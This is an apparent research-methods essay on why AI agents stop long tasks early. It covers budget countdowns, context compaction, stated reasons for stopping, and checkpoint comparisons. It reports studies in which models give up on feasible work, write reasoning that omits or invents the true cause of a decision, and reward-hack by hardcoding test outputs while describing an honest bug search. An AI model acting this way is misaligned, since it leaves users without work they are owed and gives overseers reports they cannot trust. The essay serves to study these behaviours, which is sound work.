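Experimenters can control the token budget that Anthropic's newer models are shown. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a beta feature in which the developer sets a token budget for a whole run and the model receives a running countdown. The budget is advisory, and a separate setting enforces the hard limit on the length of each response, so the developer can change the displayed budget without changing the hard limit. By late November 2026 the feature covered Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and several other models.

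The display conditions are therefore easy to run on these models, within some limits. The smallest permitted budget is 20,000 tokens. Only the model can see the countdown, so the experimenter has to work out its value at each point. The countdown tracks the new tokens the agent generates or receives during the run, not the size of the context. In Anthropic's worked example, three requests in a run with a 100,000-token budget use 5,000, 6,800 and 7,200 tokens. This leaves 81,000, even though the client resends the growing history with every request.

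That method of counting has mistakenly produced a display that was too low. In a June 2026 version of the page, Anthropic warns developers who resend the full history not to also reduce the budget by the tokens already used, because the countdown would fall too fast and the model would wrap up earlier than the real budget allows. Double-counting the first two requests in the example would show the model roughly 76,400 tokens when 88,200 remain. Anthropic thus predicts the result of the false-display experiment for its own models, though it gives no data.

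In the June version, Anthropic also warns about budgets that are accurately stated but far too small, such as 20,000 tokens for a coding task of several hours. The model may refuse the task, drastically reduce its scope or stop with a partial result. Anthropic advises developers who see unexpected early stops after setting a budget to raise it before investigating anything else. That is sound advice for developers, but experimenters should separate these cases from those in which the displayed budget was enough.

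The feature complicates the forced-continuation test. Anthropic treats a new user message as the start of a new turn with a fresh budget, although for now the countdown still includes any earlier history left in the context. A message containing only "Continue" can therefore change the remaining budget shown to the model. To isolate the effect of overriding the stop, experimenters should calculate the new figure and hold it constant across conditions.

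### The NVIDIA study

The studies with published numbers have mostly varied the real budget and told the model the true figure. In *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, Devoto, Vem and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with context budgets from 8K to 512K tokens. They ran the models in NOOA, NVIDIA's open-source harness, on the 90 research questions about US federal finances in OfficeQA Pro v2 and 22 machine-learning competitions from MLE-bench Lite.

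They compared two ways of keeping the context within its budget. In the first, the harness summarised the history whenever it reached 80 percent of the budget, keeping the initial instructions and the ten most recent events. In the second, the model decided when to replace part of its history with a summary, and could retrieve the originals later. In this second setup, the model was shown a live usage indicator, told to consider compacting only at 85 percent, and warned when it was close to the limit. If a request exceeded the limit, the harness deleted the oldest events and tried again, and after three failures the run counted as a wrong answer.

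Control over the context helped some models a lot when the budget was small. On the research questions with a 32K budget, GPT-6.1 Sol's score rose from 21 to 56 percent. Kimi K3's rose only from 41 to 43 percent at that budget, but it processed 36 million input tokens in total instead of 62 million. Opus 5.5 did worse with control than without it until the budget was large enough for the two methods to give similar results. The effects on the machine-learning tasks were much smaller, probably because those tasks need less context.

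The models also used their control over compaction differently. GPT-6.1 Sol, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro compacted in 42 to 53 percent of tasks, while Opus 5.5 did so in only 4 percent. After compaction, the next request was typically 3.7 times smaller for GPT-6.1 Sol, 2.1 times for Kimi K3, 1.8 times for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 1.5 times for Opus 5.5.

The finding closest to early stopping is about what models did after the first warning. At the 64K budget, Devoto and colleagues followed each run from that warning until the model either compacted or gave a final answer. Opus 5.5 mostly acknowledged the warning and returned an answer, while the other three mostly compacted. GPT-6.1 Sol read the compaction tool's documentation first in 69 percent of these episodes, DeepSeek V4 Pro inspected its event history first in 46 percent, and Kimi K3 compacted straight away in 49 percent.

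Opus 5.5's final answers after the warning are stop events, but whether they were early stops depends on how much evidence the model still needed, which Devoto and colleagues don't report for these episodes. A model may reach the warning just as it finds the last figure it needs. Opus 5.5's poor scores at small budgets are equally consistent with premature answers and with lost evidence, since the harness deletes old events from a model that won't compact.

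The warning was also true, and a model that has a nearly full context, isn't going to compact and faces a hard limit has a decent reason to answer. Because every run that neared the limit got the warning, the study can't separate the effect of the warning from that of the crowded context. An experimenter could separate them by continuing saved runs from just before the warning, with and without it, and then sending the same warning to copies that really have 512K of room. If Opus 5.5 answered just as often in those copies, the cause would be the warning rather than the crowded context.

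The sweep from 8K to 512K has the same limitation, because the usage indicator was always accurate and so the displayed and real budgets changed together. Comparing the two methods of managing context doesn't isolate the effect of the display either, because the model gained the compaction tool, the indicator, the timing instruction and the warning together.

### Compacting early and stopping early

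Devoto and colleagues removed the prompt's instruction to consider compacting only at 85 percent and measured how full the context was when each model first compacted. Kimi K3's median fell from about 84 percent to 29 percent of a 128K budget, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's fell from 83 to 40 percent of a 256K budget. GPT-6.1 Sol changed less. Opus 5.5 almost never compacted with the instruction but did so regularly without it, at a median of 16 percent of a 128K budget.

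One sentence in the prompt moved this behaviour more than most people would expect, so two harnesses that differ in a single such sentence may be testing quite different agents. (The medians exaggerate the precision a little. A run that ends at half its budget can't contribute a compaction at 84 percent, so the two conditions cover different sets of tasks.)

Devoto and colleagues call early compaction "context anxiety", the term Cognition used for wrapping up, but the two behaviours are different. A model that compacts when its window is 29 percent full loses detail while it still has plenty of room, but it keeps working, whereas a model that answers at the first warning ends the run. Compaction can even replace wrapping up because it makes room to continue, so a model that compacts readily may stop less often.

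With the timing instruction, Opus 5.5 hardly ever compacted, and at the 64K budget it mostly answered when warned. Without the instruction, it compacted early and often. Perhaps the instruction discouraged Opus 5.5 from compacting to continue, as it otherwise would have, so it answered instead. This explanation is a guess, because Devoto and colleagues report compaction timing and scores for the version without the instruction, but not how often the models answered under pressure. An experiment on early stopping should record stopping, compacting and carrying on as three separate outcomes.

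Early compaction also lowered some models' scores. At budgets of 128K and above, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about 8 points below the harness-managed baseline when the instruction was missing. GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus 5.5 showed no comparable change. Devoto and colleagues suggest that the penalties for long outputs in Kimi K3's RL may have taught it to use fewer tokens, but didn't test this.

### A stop before compaction

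Compaction might itself trigger stopping, since it replaces the agent's working history with a summary. It didn't in one case that Liu and colleagues report in *SkillHorizon*, where GPT-5.6 Sol gave up after 11 of 81 pages, before the harness had compacted anything. Compaction started at an estimated 200,000 input tokens and the harness could hold 480,000, so the context was less than half full.

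This rules out compaction and a nearly full window as causes of the stop in that run. The remaining possible causes are the growth of the context up to that point, the size of the assignment, and the large stated allowance of tool calls, which may have made the job look enormous. One trajectory can't show how common such stops are. A useful follow-up would count the stops before the first compaction across all runs and compare the hazard of stopping before and after it, at similar amounts of remaining work.

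Liu and colleagues also ran GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding harness, on 50 of the finance tasks, ten from each workload band, with the same tool allowances. The model completed 42 of the 50 in Codex, compared with 9 in the original harness. Failed final answers fell from 38 to 8, and runs that exhausted their allowance fell from 3 to none.

The weights and tasks were the same, so the original failures can't have come from a simple inability to do the work. But several things about the harness changed together, and any of them could account for the gap. In Codex the model called the business tools directly, while in the original harness it had to write each action as a structured text object. Codex also used its own automatic compaction and a different provider route. The original prompt explicitly allowed the model to end a task unfinished.

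The gap also may not reflect early stopping. In the main evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol completed between 86 and 94 percent of its local goals on finance tasks in every workload band, while its rate of full success fell from 66.7 percent to zero. It mostly reached the end but failed the final checks. It stopped much earlier on other tasks, such as the largest logistics ones, where it completed only 14.3 percent of its goals. The Codex result is therefore strong evidence that the harness affects success, but much weaker evidence that it affects early stopping. Running the logistics or document tasks in Codex would be a better test of the effect on stopping.

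Experimenters should swap harness components one at a time. They could keep the original harness and replace only its instructions about ending, then only the tool format, then only the compaction policy. If a full set of runs is too expensive, continuing a few dozen saved runs under each version would be enough to show whether the stopping hazard changes.

### Other explanations for a context effect

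If the stopping hazard rises with the number of tokens in context, with no budget display and the same work remaining, the agent may have become less capable. According to Anthropic's documentation, accuracy and recall degrade as the token count grows, a phenomenon known as context rot. An agent that fails to recall a requirement from 90,000 tokens earlier may stop because it judges the task complete.

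Losing access to earlier material seems to make agents less accurate. Liu and colleagues found that agents' first attempts at a step passed 84.5 percent of the time when the required inputs were still in the context and 77.2 percent when compaction had removed them. Repeated attempts narrowed the gap to 1.9 points, but took about twice as many extra checks. Part of the gap may have other causes, since the two groups of steps can differ in difficulty and timing. Removing material by compaction also isn't quite the same as leaving it buried in a long context.

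To test whether forgetting explains the length effect, the experimenter can copy the run at the point where the conditions branch and ask the copy to list what remains to be done, leaving the original undisturbed. If agents with long contexts give incomplete lists, the effect may be due to forgetting. If their lists are as good as those of agents with short contexts but they still stop more often, forgetting isn't the explanation. The experimenter can also repeat the full requirements at the end of the context in both conditions, which should remove most of the effect if forgetting caused it.

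Task scores can't replace these checks. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* reports that Sonnet 4.5 scored 43 percent on BrowseComp, a web-search benchmark, regardless of its compaction budget. The score could stay flat even if stopping changed a lot, for instance if the model continued in more runs but would have failed those extra runs either way.

Lengthening the context also tends to change the task. Irrelevant documents can distract the agent or lead it to think it should have used them. A better method is to give the same history in a terse version and a wordy one. The agent takes the same actions in both, but the tools return the last 20 lines of each log in one version and all 5,000 in the other. The wordy version may still contain useful details, so the experimenter should choose logs whose omitted lines are routine.

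Devoto and colleagues shrank the budget instead of using padding, so that an ordinary task would reach or come close to the limit. They acknowledge that this is only a proxy for a long task, and that deleting old events at the limit can affect scores. Another drawback for research on stopping is that the limit is real, so stopping near it may be reasonable.

Budget notices can be read as instructions. "Only 40,000 tokens remain" describes the budget, but in ordinary English it is also a hint to hurry up. Anthropic says its countdown exists to help the model pace itself and "finish gracefully". An agent that wraps up on seeing a low figure may be responding to what it takes as a request, without believing that it is about to run out.

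One control is to compare notices that differ only in whether the budget figure is high or low. Because their wording and position are the same, a difference in the agent's behavior can't come from the interruption itself. A placebo notice about something irrelevant, such as free disk space, tests whether status messages in general prompt the agent to report back. The experimenter can also remove the reason to hurry by stating that the harness will save the work and extend the budget whenever it runs out. An agent that still stops at 40,000 tokens after that assurance is hard to call prudent, though it may not trust the assurance.

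### From the trigger to its origin

Suppose a false display of 40,000 tokens doubles the stop hazard, a false display of 900,000 removes most early stops, and the controls rule out forgetting, padding and the harness as causes. This would show that the displayed budget triggers stopping, but RL, supervised examples or both could still have taught the model that response. The model may even have learned it from pretraining text, where people also hurry when they are running out of something.

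Rewording the notice can give some evidence of where the agent's reaction comes from. If the agent reacts to the exact format of its developer's notices but ignores the same information in plain English, it almost certainly learned the reaction from training that used that format. If it reacts to any wording, general language understanding might explain the reaction. Neither result separates RL from supervised fine-tuning, because a developer could use the same notices in both.

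A null result is limited in the same way. An agent whose stopping hazard doesn't change with context length or the budget display may still have a habit of stopping after a certain amount of work, which either rewards or examples could have instilled. The difference between Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 suggests that the reaction to a limit can change from one model to the next, but the two models differ in too many ways to tell which part of training changed it. To find out, an experimenter has to give the same saved runs and displays to checkpoints from different stages of one model's training.

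## Reading the reasons a model gives for stopping

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and often explain why they are about to stop. A model might write that the work is done, or that the full answer would be too long. These statements are easy to collect because the logs usually contain them, and they can suggest a trigger that the experimenter hadn't thought of varying. But they are still text generated by the model, so they need to be checked against the facts of the run and then tested in an experiment.

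### Collecting and coding the reasons

The experimenter collects everything the model wrote between the last tool result and the stop event. Two or more coders (people or language models) then assign each passage a reason from a fixed list, without seeing which model wrote it or how the run scored. The list needs a "no reason given" option, because without it coders will tend to choose a reason even when the model gave none. The experimenter then compares each reason with what was true at the time.

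| Stated reason | Fact to compare it with | Change that removes the reason |
|---|---|---|
| The work is done | Requirements met in the final files or database | List the outstanding requirements |
| The output would be too long | Tokens the full output needs, and the output limit | Let the agent deliver it in parts |
| The budget is nearly gone | Tokens, steps and minutes left | Show an ample budget |
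| The agent is stuck | Whether it continues once it has the next step | Supply that step |
| The user would prefer less | The user's instructions | State that the user wants all of it |

The coders should also read a sample of turns after which the agent carried on. If 30 percent of stops follow a remark about length, but 28 percent of these turns contain the same remark, the remark barely predicts stopping.

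Raw agreement between coders is a poor measure of their reliability because coders can agree by chance. Two coders who each flag 30 percent of passages at random will agree on 58 percent of them (both flag 9 percent and neither flags 49 percent). Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement, so it is the better figure to report.

### Complaints about length in the Tower of Hanoi

*Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of this kind. It tested six models on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $n$ disks takes $2^n - 1$ moves, which is 7 for three disks and 4,095 for twelve. Each model was given 30 problems at each of nine sizes between 2 and 12 disks. API errors reduced the 1,620 attempts to 1,585.

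Igbinedion and colleagues use "context anxiety" in another sense, to mean worry about running out of tokens when enough remain to finish. Their measure is narrower. A judge model read the reasoning and counted remarks that the final answer would be too long or impractical to write out. They called a failed attempt anxiety-driven if the model gave up while claiming a lack of resources, and capability-driven if it tried and got the puzzle wrong. But the judge's instructions cover only the remarks, not whether the model gave up, so an attempt that called the answer too long and then gave a complete but wrong solution could be classed as anxiety-driven.

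| Model | Anxiety-driven share of failures | Output limit (tokens) | Approximate tokens needed for 12 disks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73.4% | 64,000 | 102,000 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.3% | 60,000 | 53,000 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% | 60,000 | 53,000 |
| o4 Mini | 19.7% | 128,000 | 53,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% | 64,000 | 102,000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% | 65,536 | 53,000 |

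The bottom three shares are too small to mean much, given how often the judges were wrong. When three people labelled 50 of the traces, their kappa with one another was 0.48, and their consensus had a kappa of 0.42 with the combined label of six judge models. The judges found a complaint in 21.2 percent of the traces where the people found none, and missed 20.0 percent of the real ones. An error rate like that could produce o4 Mini's 19.7 percent without a single real complaint. Gemini's 5.1 percent is well below it, so the judges probably made false alarms at different rates for different models. The six judges agreed with one another 77.9 percent of the time. (It is also unclear who did the judging. Igbinedion and colleagues attribute the main results to a single judge in one place and to the panel's average in another.)

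The high shares for Sonnet 3.7 and DeepSeek R1 are much harder to attribute to judging errors. Their responses seemed to contain many complaints about length, and both models refused nearly all of the hardest problems.

### Whether the solutions fitted

The two Claude models could not write out the twelve-disk solution within their 64,000-token limit, according to Igbinedion and colleagues' own figures. A move takes about 25 tokens with Claude's tokenizer and 13 with the others, so the solution needs about 102,000 tokens from Claude. A Claude model that declined to write it out because it was too long was therefore correct, although the paper states that every problem was well within the models' limits.

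This affects much of the headline figure. Based on the published accuracies, Sonnet 3.7 failed about 86 problems, 30 of which had twelve disks. If it complained about length on all 30, removing them would lower the anxiety-driven share of its failures from 73 to roughly 59 percent. Sonnet 4.5's 10.7 percent is about eight failures, all of which could have been on twelve-disk problems.

The solution barely fit for DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, leaving them fewer than 7,000 tokens for the reasoning that the prompt also called for. With ten disks, every model had ample room, since the longest solution took about 26,000 tokens.

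The estimates above are rough because the accuracy figures also have problems. Sonnet 4.5 is listed as solving 2 percent of the twelve-disk puzzles, which is impossible if a solution needs 102,000 tokens and the limit is 64,000. Several other entries, such as 98 percent, can't come from 30 problems, because a single mistake lowers the score to 96.7 percent.

A cleaner test is a second task, in which the models had to find the shortest path across a grid of up to 12 by 12 squares. The longest solution has 24 moves of two words each, or about 100 tokens, so a complaint about length is plainly wrong. Igbinedion and colleagues estimate 7,000 tokens because their formula assumes that the model redraws the grid after every move, but the prompt asks only for the moves. Attempts with a complaint were also less accurate, though the comparison doesn't adjust for the model or the size of the grid.

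### From complaint to failure

To estimate what the complaints cost, Igbinedion and colleagues fitted a regression to the Hanoi results:

$$Y_{idm} = \alpha + \beta\, C_{idm} + \mu_m + \gamma_d + \varepsilon_{idm}$$

Here $Y_{idm}$ is 1 if model $m$ solved problem $i$ with $d$ disks and 0 otherwise, and $C_{idm}$ indicates whether it complained about length. The terms $\mu_m$ and $\gamma_d$ account for each model's average ability and each size's average difficulty. The estimate of $\beta$ is −0.153, with a standard error of 0.026. Attempts with a complaint were about 15 percentage points less likely to succeed, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 10 to 20 points.

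They interpret this as the effect of context anxiety on accuracy, but the regression can't establish that. A model that writes "too long to list" and then leaves out the moves has failed by definition, so the complaint and the failure may be the same event. An attempt that has already gone wrong may also prompt the complaint. And the regression adjusts for model and puzzle size separately, but not for how differences between models change with size. o4 Mini and Gemini both solved every puzzle with three disks, but with eight disks o4 Mini solved 61 percent and Gemini 22 percent.

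Giving up alone doesn't explain the token counts either. Correct answers with a complaint were 54 percent longer than those without one on the Hanoi task, after the same adjustments, but shorter on the grid task.

Igbinedion and colleagues propose that models give up because they overestimate how many tokens a solution will take. The models overestimated the length of their answers by about 24 percent in runs with a complaint and underestimated it by 19 percent in the other runs. But they made these estimates after finishing, when a prompt gave them the completed answer and asked them to count its tokens. The result therefore measures how well a model counts tokens in text it can see, and can't show how many tokens it expected a solution to take when it stopped.

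The pattern could even arise if the model tends to guess a middling number. A model that answered "1,000" every time would overestimate an 800-token answer by 25 percent and underestimate a 1,250-token answer by 20 percent. If the runs with complaints had shorter final answers, as abandoned solutions would, the difference in length alone could produce the pattern.

A 24 percent error is also too small to make a solution that fits within the 60,000-token limit appear too long on most of these puzzles. A ten-disk solution takes about 13,000 tokens when counted without Claude's tokenizer, and even an estimate of 16,500 would be well under the limit. Only a twelve-disk solution is close enough to the limit for an error of that size to make it appear too long.

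A better experiment would copy the run before the attempt and ask the copy how many tokens the full solution needs and how many it can write. A wrong forecast might still accompany the stop without causing it, so the experiment should also give another set of copies the correct figures. If those copies stop less often, the wrong forecast probably contributed to the stopping.

### Training the complaint away

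Igbinedion and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. They collected solutions from several stronger models and from GPT-OSS-20B itself, kept the correct ones that didn't complain about length, and trained the model to imitate the reasoning but not the final moves. In one version, they trained on even numbers of disks and tested on odd numbers. They also trained a control model on the same amount of data, drawn from all correct solutions, including those with complaints.

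| Test | Before | Complaints filtered out | All correct solutions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 disks | 96.7% | 96.7% | 93.3% |
| 5 disks | 76.7% | 83.3% | 46.7% |
| 7 disks | 3.3% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| 5 × 5 grid | 3.3% | 30.0% | 23.3% |
| 7 × 7 grid | 0.0% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| 9 × 9 grid | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The rate of complaints fell from 28 to 12 percent with five disks and from 63 to 34 percent with seven, but accuracy on the Hanoi puzzles barely changed. If each figure is based on 30 problems, as the percentages suggest, the filtered model solved two more puzzles than before with five disks and one more with seven. We would expect so small an improvement if many of the complaints weren't causing the failures.

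The control is valuable, and the gap between the two trained models with five disks (about 25 solved against 14) is hard to attribute to chance. But on the smallest grids the control model made most of the same improvement, so filtering can't explain much of that gain. Igbinedion and colleagues also give no complaint rates for the control, so we can't tell whether the filter reduced complaints or whether any training on correct solutions would have. Training on text without a certain remark should make the remark rarer, even if the decision behind it doesn't change. There is some evidence that the decision did change, since the filtered model wrote as many as 38,000 tokens on puzzles it failed.

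The result shows that the behaviour is easy to change, but not where the complaints came from. Supervised training can suppress a habit whether the model picked it up from web text, example answers or RL. An experiment on the origin of the complaints has to change the earlier training.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

The same puzzle had already caused an argument in 2025 about whether models stop because they can't go on. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper from Apple, gave reasoning models four kinds of puzzle in increasing sizes. The models at first reasoned for longer as the puzzles grew. Near the size at which their accuracy collapsed to almost zero, they began to reason for less time, although most were far below their limits. The drop was largest in OpenAI's o3-mini and smaller in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. (These models are now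 well out of date, and what shrank was the reasoning before the answer, so this is a stop within a single reply.)

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, argued that the models were abbreviating their answers. In someone else's replication, a model had written "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Lawsen estimated ten tokens per move, so a 64,000-token limit would fit twelve or perhaps thirteen disks. He concedes that most models collapsed before nine. Real limits therefore can't explain the result, and Lawsen suggests that the models stopped because they wrongly perceived limits. He also asked several models for a program that prints the fifteen-disk solution, and they nearly always wrote a correct one, although he ran few trials.

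The program shows that the models had learned the method, but not that they could have carried it out for 32,767 moves. Lawsen's quotation is also weak evidence about why the models stopped. People who write out long lists often break off with a similar remark, so a model could have inherited both the stop and the remark from ordinary text.

Shojaee and colleagues replied that the models went wrong well before the length of the answer could matter. With eight disks, the first illegal move typically came at about move 40 of 255, and with ten disks it came within the first 100 of 1,023. Giving the models the algorithm didn't help. This is good evidence that the models made real mistakes, but it doesn't settle why they reasoned for less time, since a model that expected an unmanageably long answer might plan it carelessly.

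*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) came closest to removing the stated reason, that the answer would be too long. Gemini 2.5 Pro was asked for only a few moves at a time, which kept each reply short. In ten trials at each size from three to ten disks, it still began to fail at around eight. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), token limits likewise weren't the main obstacle with up to eight disks and a budget of 30,000 tokens. Length therefore can't be the whole explanation, at least for these models.

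The setup affected persistence, though. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had two copies of the model take turns on the same puzzle, the pair did worse, failing from about four disks, but kept using tokens, whereas failures in the other setup were short. The pair often moved the disks back and forth indefinitely without breaking a rule.

Some of the river-crossing puzzles in the original study had no solution, as Lawsen pointed out, and a model is right to give up on an impossible puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues later dropped those puzzles.

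*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) compared attempts at the same problem and found that failed attempts had longer reasoning than successful ones, so models do not generally reason less when they are about to fail. A model may still reason less on a twelve-disk puzzle than on an eight-disk one, even if it reasons longest on the eight-disk attempts that fail.

### Whether a stated reason reflects the cause

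Models often omit what influenced them. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) summarises work by Chen and colleagues (2025), who put six kinds of hint into prompts and checked whether models that used a hint said so. The models mentioned the hint in well under 20 percent of cases. RL that rewarded correct answers made models more honest in their reasoning at first, but the improvement soon levelled off.

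Whether a model acknowledges an influence also seems to depend on the kind of influence. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek R1 acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints and fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones. If stopping works similarly, a count of stated reasons will overrepresent the ones models mention most readily. For example, a model may cite a budget limit more often than the fact that similar runs usually end at about that point, because the budget limit sounds more respectable.

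There is also evidence that a model may settle on an action before it writes its reasoning. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to predict whether two small reasoning models would call a tool or answer directly. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity. Before the model had written any reasoning, the probe scored above 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

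They then pushed the internal activity towards or away from a tool call. At the strongest setting, this reversed between 11 and 79 percent of the choices, depending on the model, the benchmark and the direction, while a push in an unrelated direction reversed none. The models often made up a justification for the new choice. Asked to play the song "Baby Shark" with only a volume control available, one model normally explained that it couldn't. After the push, it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100. On one benchmark, two judge models agreed on the label for 58 of the choices that a push towards a tool call had reversed in Qwen3-4B. In 53 of these, they judged that the reasoning invented facts, values or wishes of the user.

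Calling a finish tool is a tool call too, so this result may also apply to early stopping. An agent could decide to call the finish tool first and then write that the user would probably prefer a short report. But the result covers only single decisions by models with 4 and 9 billion parameters, and nobody has shown the same for the end of a long run. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports little success in changing the answers of the one reasoning model it tried to steer.

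An experimenter can look for an early decision without reading the network's activity. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) cut off a model's reasoning after each sentence and forced it to answer at once. Qwen3-4B changed its answer during the reasoning in only 32 percent of queries, and it wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change. When the task was to choose a tool, the choice almost never changed.

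The same procedure would work on a saved agent run, if the experimenter can edit the model's reasoning:

1. Take the reasoning before a stop and cut it after each sentence, including once before it begins.
2. Force the model to choose its next action at each cut, many times over.
3. Plot how often it chooses to finish.

If it finishes 85 percent of the time before it has written any reasoning, a remark about length five sentences later can't have produced the decision. If the rate is 5 percent at the start and jumps to 90 percent after that remark, the remark probably did matter. (An early decision isn't proof of a false reason. An agent whose tests have all passed may decide at once to stop, and then truthfully explain that the tests have passed.)

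A model's written reasoning sometimes develops alongside its answer rather than after it. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used similar methods on two much larger models, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. On questions that mostly need recall, the final answer was detectable long before the written reasoning revealed it. On graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek R1's internal answer and written reasoning developed at about the same pace, and the gap between the two was also smaller for GPT-OSS-120B than on the recall questions. Backtracking appeared almost entirely in responses where the model's internal confidence also shifted a lot.

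Some stops are probably more like recall, and others more like a hard science question. An agent that has to check 81 pages against a specification has something to work out, while one that habitually stops after forty calls does not. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) surveys research that shows a similar split in reward hacking, where a model earns a high score without doing the intended task. Models often reveal hacks that take several steps of planning, but often don't mention simple ones. Stopping takes almost no planning, so we should expect models not to mention their motive for it.

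### Removing the stated reason

The counterfactual check removes the stated reason and tests whether the model still stops. The last column of the table above lists the change to make for each reason. For a model that claims to be out of budget, the change is to display an ample budget, as described in the previous section.

The experimenter restores the run to the point just before the reasoning that led to the stop, so that the old explanation isn't in the context. Some copies then continue unchanged, and others continue with the new budget display. The unchanged copies are essential because stopping is partly random. If the agent had a 30 percent chance of stopping at that point, about 70 percent of the copies will continue even without the new display, and an experimenter who ran only the changed copies could wrongly credit the display.

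Experimenters should then test each change on stops with every stated reason. Suppose that, among runs in which the agent had claimed to be out of budget, 60 percent of the unchanged copies stop again, but only 15 percent of the copies shown an ample budget do. This would seem to support the stated reason, unless the same display also cuts stopping from 60 to 15 percent in runs where the agent had claimed to be finished. In that case, the stated reasons don't help identify which stops depend on the budget. The display might be working as general encouragement, which a placebo notice would help to detect.

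The coders should also read the new reasoning. An agent that can no longer cite a limited budget may still stop and write that the user would prefer something concise. If it gives a new reason each time the old one becomes false, the decision to stop probably came before the reasons.

This check is unreliable when the change also alters the task. Asking for a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time removes length as a reason to stop, but it also makes the model read the disk positions again in each request. A better-controlled test would keep the task the same and tell the model that it can continue the list over as many replies as it needs.

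### Rewarded stops and borrowed reasons

A model may give no reason for a habit it learned through RL, because the reward usually depends only on the result. For example, the coding agent described earlier earns full marks for stopping once the visible tests pass. If one run ends with a remark that the remaining features are optional and another ends with no remark, both get full marks, so training makes both endings more likely, whether or not the features were optional. If the reward also penalises length, the run without the explanation scores slightly higher.

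The probability of stopping after a history $h$ depends on the reasoning $r$ that the model might write:

$$P(\text{stop} \mid h) = \sum_r P(r \mid h)\, P(\text{stop} \mid h, r)$$

RL can make a model stop more often in two ways. It can make stopping more likely after any reasoning, even reasoning unrelated to stopping. Or it can make the model write more of the reasons that tend to precede a stop, in which case the model reuses explanations it had already learned from pretraining and supervised examples. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) gives a coding example of a reused explanation, in which a model hardcodes the outputs that the visible tests expect while its reasoning describes an honest search for the bug.

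In the second case, a stated reason can pass the counterfactual check even though the stopping came from RL. When the agent sees that it has plenty of budget, it no longer writes about its budget and so continues, but reward may have taught it to write about its budget in the first place.

A missing reason does not point to RL either, since supervised examples can also end abruptly or with stock closing remarks. A mention of satisfying the grader would be a more specific clue, though the model could have learned to write about graders from ordinary text. Comparing the two probabilities in the sum before and after RL is more promising, since it would show whether the model now gives certain reasons more often or has become more likely to stop regardless of the reason it gives.

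## Comparing base, instruction-tuned and RL checkpoints on the same tasks

In a checkpoint comparison, the experimenter gives the same tasks to copies of one model saved after each stage of training, and looks for the stage after which early stops become common. This requires the weights of every copy but no new training. Many developers release only their finished model, so the comparison is possible for just a few open model families.

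The procedure is as follows:

1. Choose a family with a checkpoint released after every stage, and record the exact version of each file.
2. Run every checkpoint on the same tasks with the same harness, sampling settings and limits. Set the limits well above what the tasks need, so that few runs end in truncation.
3. Record how each run ended and how much of the required work was complete by then. Malformed commands and crashes need categories of their own.
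4. Estimate each checkpoint's stop hazard at each step, using only the steps at which work remained.
5. Compare each checkpoint with its parent, the checkpoint from which its training started, task by task.

The experimenter should choose the measure of change before looking at the results, because the choice can determine which training stage appears to have the largest effect. Suppose the hazard per step is 0.2 percent in the base model, 0.8 percent after SFT, 1.0 percent after DPO and 2.0 percent after RL. RL adds the most percentage points, 1.0 against 0.6 for SFT, but SFT quadruples the hazard while RL doubles it. The share of runs that stop within 100 steps also rises more at SFT (from 18 to 55 percent) than at RL (from 63 to 87 percent).

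### Families with every stage released

Olmo 3 is the most useful family because three lines of training start from the same base model. Think writes out its reasoning before it answers, Instruct answers directly, and RL-Zero applies RL directly to the base model. Ettinger and colleagues also released the training data for each line and intermediate checkpoints from within the training stages.

| Family | Released checkpoints, in training order | Particular use |
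|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think | Base, SFT, DPO, RL | The full sequence, with public data |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | Base, Think-SFT, Instruct-SFT, DPO, RL | The same methods with different data |
| Olmo 3 RL-Zero | Base, RL | RL without SFT or DPO |
| Tülu 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B, SFT, DPO, RL | A base model from another developer |
| OLMo 2 | Base, SFT, DPO, RL | Four sizes, from 1B to 32B |
| Apertus 1.5 | Base, SFT, RL, DPO, final | RL before DPO |
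| Tülu 2, Zephyr | SFT, DPO | No RL stage |

*Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) gives the exact sequence of checkpoint files for most of these model families. It identifies each file by a snapshot hash, which changes if the developer replaces the file. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, lists the stages of Apertus 1.5, part of a Swiss family of open models, in the order shown here.

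Some model families also include checkpoints with different amounts of RL. OLMo 2 1B has a checkpoint from partway through its RL, and Ettinger and colleagues made Olmo 3.1 Think 32B by extending the original model's RL. If a model is learning to stop from reward, more RL should usually move the hazard further in the same direction, at least until the habit is fully learned.

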